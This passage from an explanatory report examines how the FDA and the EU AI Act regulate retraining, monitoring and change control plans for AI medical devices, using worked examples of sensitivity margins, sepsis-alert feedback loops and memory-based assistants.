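One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity, the share of real episodes it catches, must not fall by more than a set margin.

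The FDA uses letters in place of figures, so suppose the original version catches 90% of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. The company runs both versions on the same 400 recorded episodes. The new version catches 89%, and the two versions disagree on 5% of the episodes. The measured loss is 1 point, but its 95% confidence interval extends to a loss of 3.2 points, which exceeds the margin, so the update fails. With the same percentages on 1,000 episodes, the interval would extend to a loss of 2.4 points and the update would pass. This requirement prevents a company from releasing a slightly worse model just because its test was too small to detect the difference.

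Every update is compared with the original device. If each were compared with the latest version instead, five updates that each lost 2 points of sensitivity could all pass, lowering it from 90% to 80%.

The table shows how the FDA classifies some of the changes in its examples.

| Device | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retrained as planned, with fewer false alarms and sensitivity within the margin | Inside the plan |
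| Patient monitor | Company also wants to claim that it predicts instability before it begins | New submission |
| Skin lesion software | Runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specification | Inside the plan |
| Skin lesion software | Analyses images from a heat-sensing camera | New submission |
| Skin lesion software | Patients use it themselves, instead of doctors | New submission |
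| Ventilator software | Retrained as planned for patients with one condition | Inside the plan |
| Ventilator software | Same planned change, but tested against a different reference standard | New submission |

Retraining unexpectedly gave the patient monitor the ability to predict instability, which could be an improvement. The change still needs a new submission because the plan has no method for testing predictions about the future. In the last row, the company made a change that the plan allowed, but it did not test it as it had promised.

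### How common plans are, and what they disclose

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The figure counts only approved plans, so it doesn't show how often companies retrain under them.

The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance a new version must reach and how users will hear about it. Companies may leave out trade secrets. Only 77 of the 168 public summaries gave any information about the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the data, and only 26 gave race or ethnicity. Without these details, an outsider can't tell whether a retrained model might work better for most patients and worse for some.

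*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update, made under a plan approved in advance, to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a scarring of the lungs) without surgery. The retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. The developers also had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients. The overall targets are fixed, but if developers compare each later version's subgroup results only with those of the version before it, a subgroup's results could decline a little with each update.

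Other countries are adopting similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, has published guidance meant to make their software rules more similar, as Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports.

### The European Union's rules on changes, logs and monitoring

The EU AI Act contains a similar exemption. The Act classes medical software that an outside body has to approve as "high-risk". If a company substantially modifies a high-risk system, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes do not count as substantial if the company determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment.

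The Act is less specific than the FDA's guidance about how a company should test each planned change, but it makes logging a legal duty. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. Companies and the organisations that use their systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months is short for studying drift. By autumn 2020, a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have had none from before the pandemic, and it could not compare one winter with the next.

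Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data for as long as the system is in use. In its guidance on change control plans, the US FDA asks companies whether they have a plan to monitor real-world performance and, if not, why they don't need one. The agency also issued draft guidance in 2025 that covers monitoring for drift after a device goes on sale, as *From Bench to Bedside* notes.

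Makers of medical devices do not yet have to comply with the Act's high-risk rules. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules apply to them from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### What practitioners told NIST

A duty to monitor is useful only if people know how to do it. For their 2026 NIST report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants had trouble detecting drift, establishing a baseline and deciding how large a deviation should trigger action. Several said that monitoring lacked trusted standards. Logs were often scattered across a system, which made it hard to reconstruct what had happened.

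One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". A change control plan can settle much of this in advance by giving the company a baseline (the original device), a list of permitted changes and a standard for accepting them. The FDA also suggests that companies decide how to respond to unexpected failures and when to return devices to an earlier version. But the NIST report focuses on generative AI, where a company may find it much harder to list the changes it will need. The report also collects experts' views and does not measure how common each problem is.

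### The case for retraining, and its risks

Retraining's main advantage for an audit is that it produces a series of fixed versions, each of which a company can test before patients depend on it. If a hospital reports a missed case, an investigator can run the same patient's data through the old and new versions to find out whether the update caused the error. RMA, the walking robot's controller, keeps the same weights but changes its internal estimate ten times a second, so an investigator would have to reconstruct its state at the moment of a fall.

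But retraining is slow. In the spring of 2020, the share of patients with a sepsis alert more than doubled within three weeks. To retrain the model, its developers would have needed enough Covid-19 patients with confirmed diagnoses, and a separate group to test it on. By the time they had both, treatments and patients might have changed again. Software fixes for Waymo's recalled cars took weeks even without waiting for a regulator's approval. Hospitals therefore need a faster response to use until a retrained model is ready, and Michigan's was to switch the alerts off.

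A retrained model can also lose old abilities through catastrophic forgetting. A sepsis model retrained mainly on pandemic patients might do worse on people recovering from planned operations, which would resume when the pandemic eased. A protocol can guard against this by requiring tests on patients from both the old and new contexts. The hospital can also keep the old version and go back to it if the old conditions return.

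The hardest problem to detect arises when a model is retrained on data that its own alerts have shaped. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain pattern of readings would develop sepsis without treatment, and the model raises an alert when the risk exceeds 30%. Doctors respond to the alerts by treating these patients early, which prevents half of the cases, so the hospital's records show sepsis in only 20% of these patients. A model retrained on those records would estimate their risk at 20% and stop raising alerts. If doctors then stopped treating such patients early, the sepsis rate would return to 40%.

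Testing the new model on recent records would not reveal the mistake, because the same treatment shaped the test data, so a predicted risk of 20% would look accurate. The FDA advises taking test data from different hospitals than the training data, but this would help only if those hospitals did not use the alert. The developers could instead record which patients received treatment after an alert and estimate what would have happened without it, but such estimates depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses this danger by requiring developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

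Despite these weaknesses, the other responses are not better in general. A module or a memory can also come from data that the system shaped, and it may go into use untested. For a diagnostic tool whose patients change over years, a tested version is worth the delay.

### Could a plan cover switching or memory?

Medical software is beginning to include systems that work more like the agents in earlier sections. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Such a device may change through its underlying model, its prompts, its retrieval method or the logic that coordinates its parts (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. The paper sets no policy but contains 26 questions, some of them about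 agents (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). One problem it raises is that a manufacturer may have to monitor a foundation model as well as its own product (summarized in National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

Under its existing guidance, the FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, including continuous ones, and for copies of a device that adapt to a particular hospital or patient. It suggests that companies set clear limits on how far automatic changes can go. Each change still has to be specific, and the company has to be able to test it.

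Switching between modules could fit these conditions fairly easily. For example, a sepsis alert might have one model for ordinary conditions and another for a respiratory epidemic. If the FDA reviewed both models and the router before approval, switching between the models would arguably be part of the device's normal operation, not a modification. The company would also have to test what happens when the router makes a mistake, such as running the epidemic model on an ordinary ward. A plan would then cover later changes, such as retraining the router or adding a third model. A system like MBCD, which creates a new policy whenever it detects an unfamiliar context, would be much harder to approve because nobody could describe the new policy in advance.

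Memory is even harder to cover in an approved plan. Such a plan could cover a monitor that stores each patient's usual heart rate and adjusts its alarm within fixed limits, because the company could test the device at both limits. A language-model assistant that writes its own notes has no comparable limits to test. It might record a patient's allergy correctly in one note and turn a single doctor's preference into a general rule in another.

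Testing after every change would not fully solve this. In the patient-monitor example, an update whose true loss was just over the margin would pass about one time in 40. That is a modest risk with one update a year, but if a device rewrote its memory every day and each version was that bad, about nine would pass in a year. The tests would also need fresh cases, or the memory might come to fit the test. A more realistic plan would restrict what the assistant may store, require a person to approve any note that affects treatment, and save a dated copy of the memory with every recommendation, so that an investigator could rerun the case with and without a given note.
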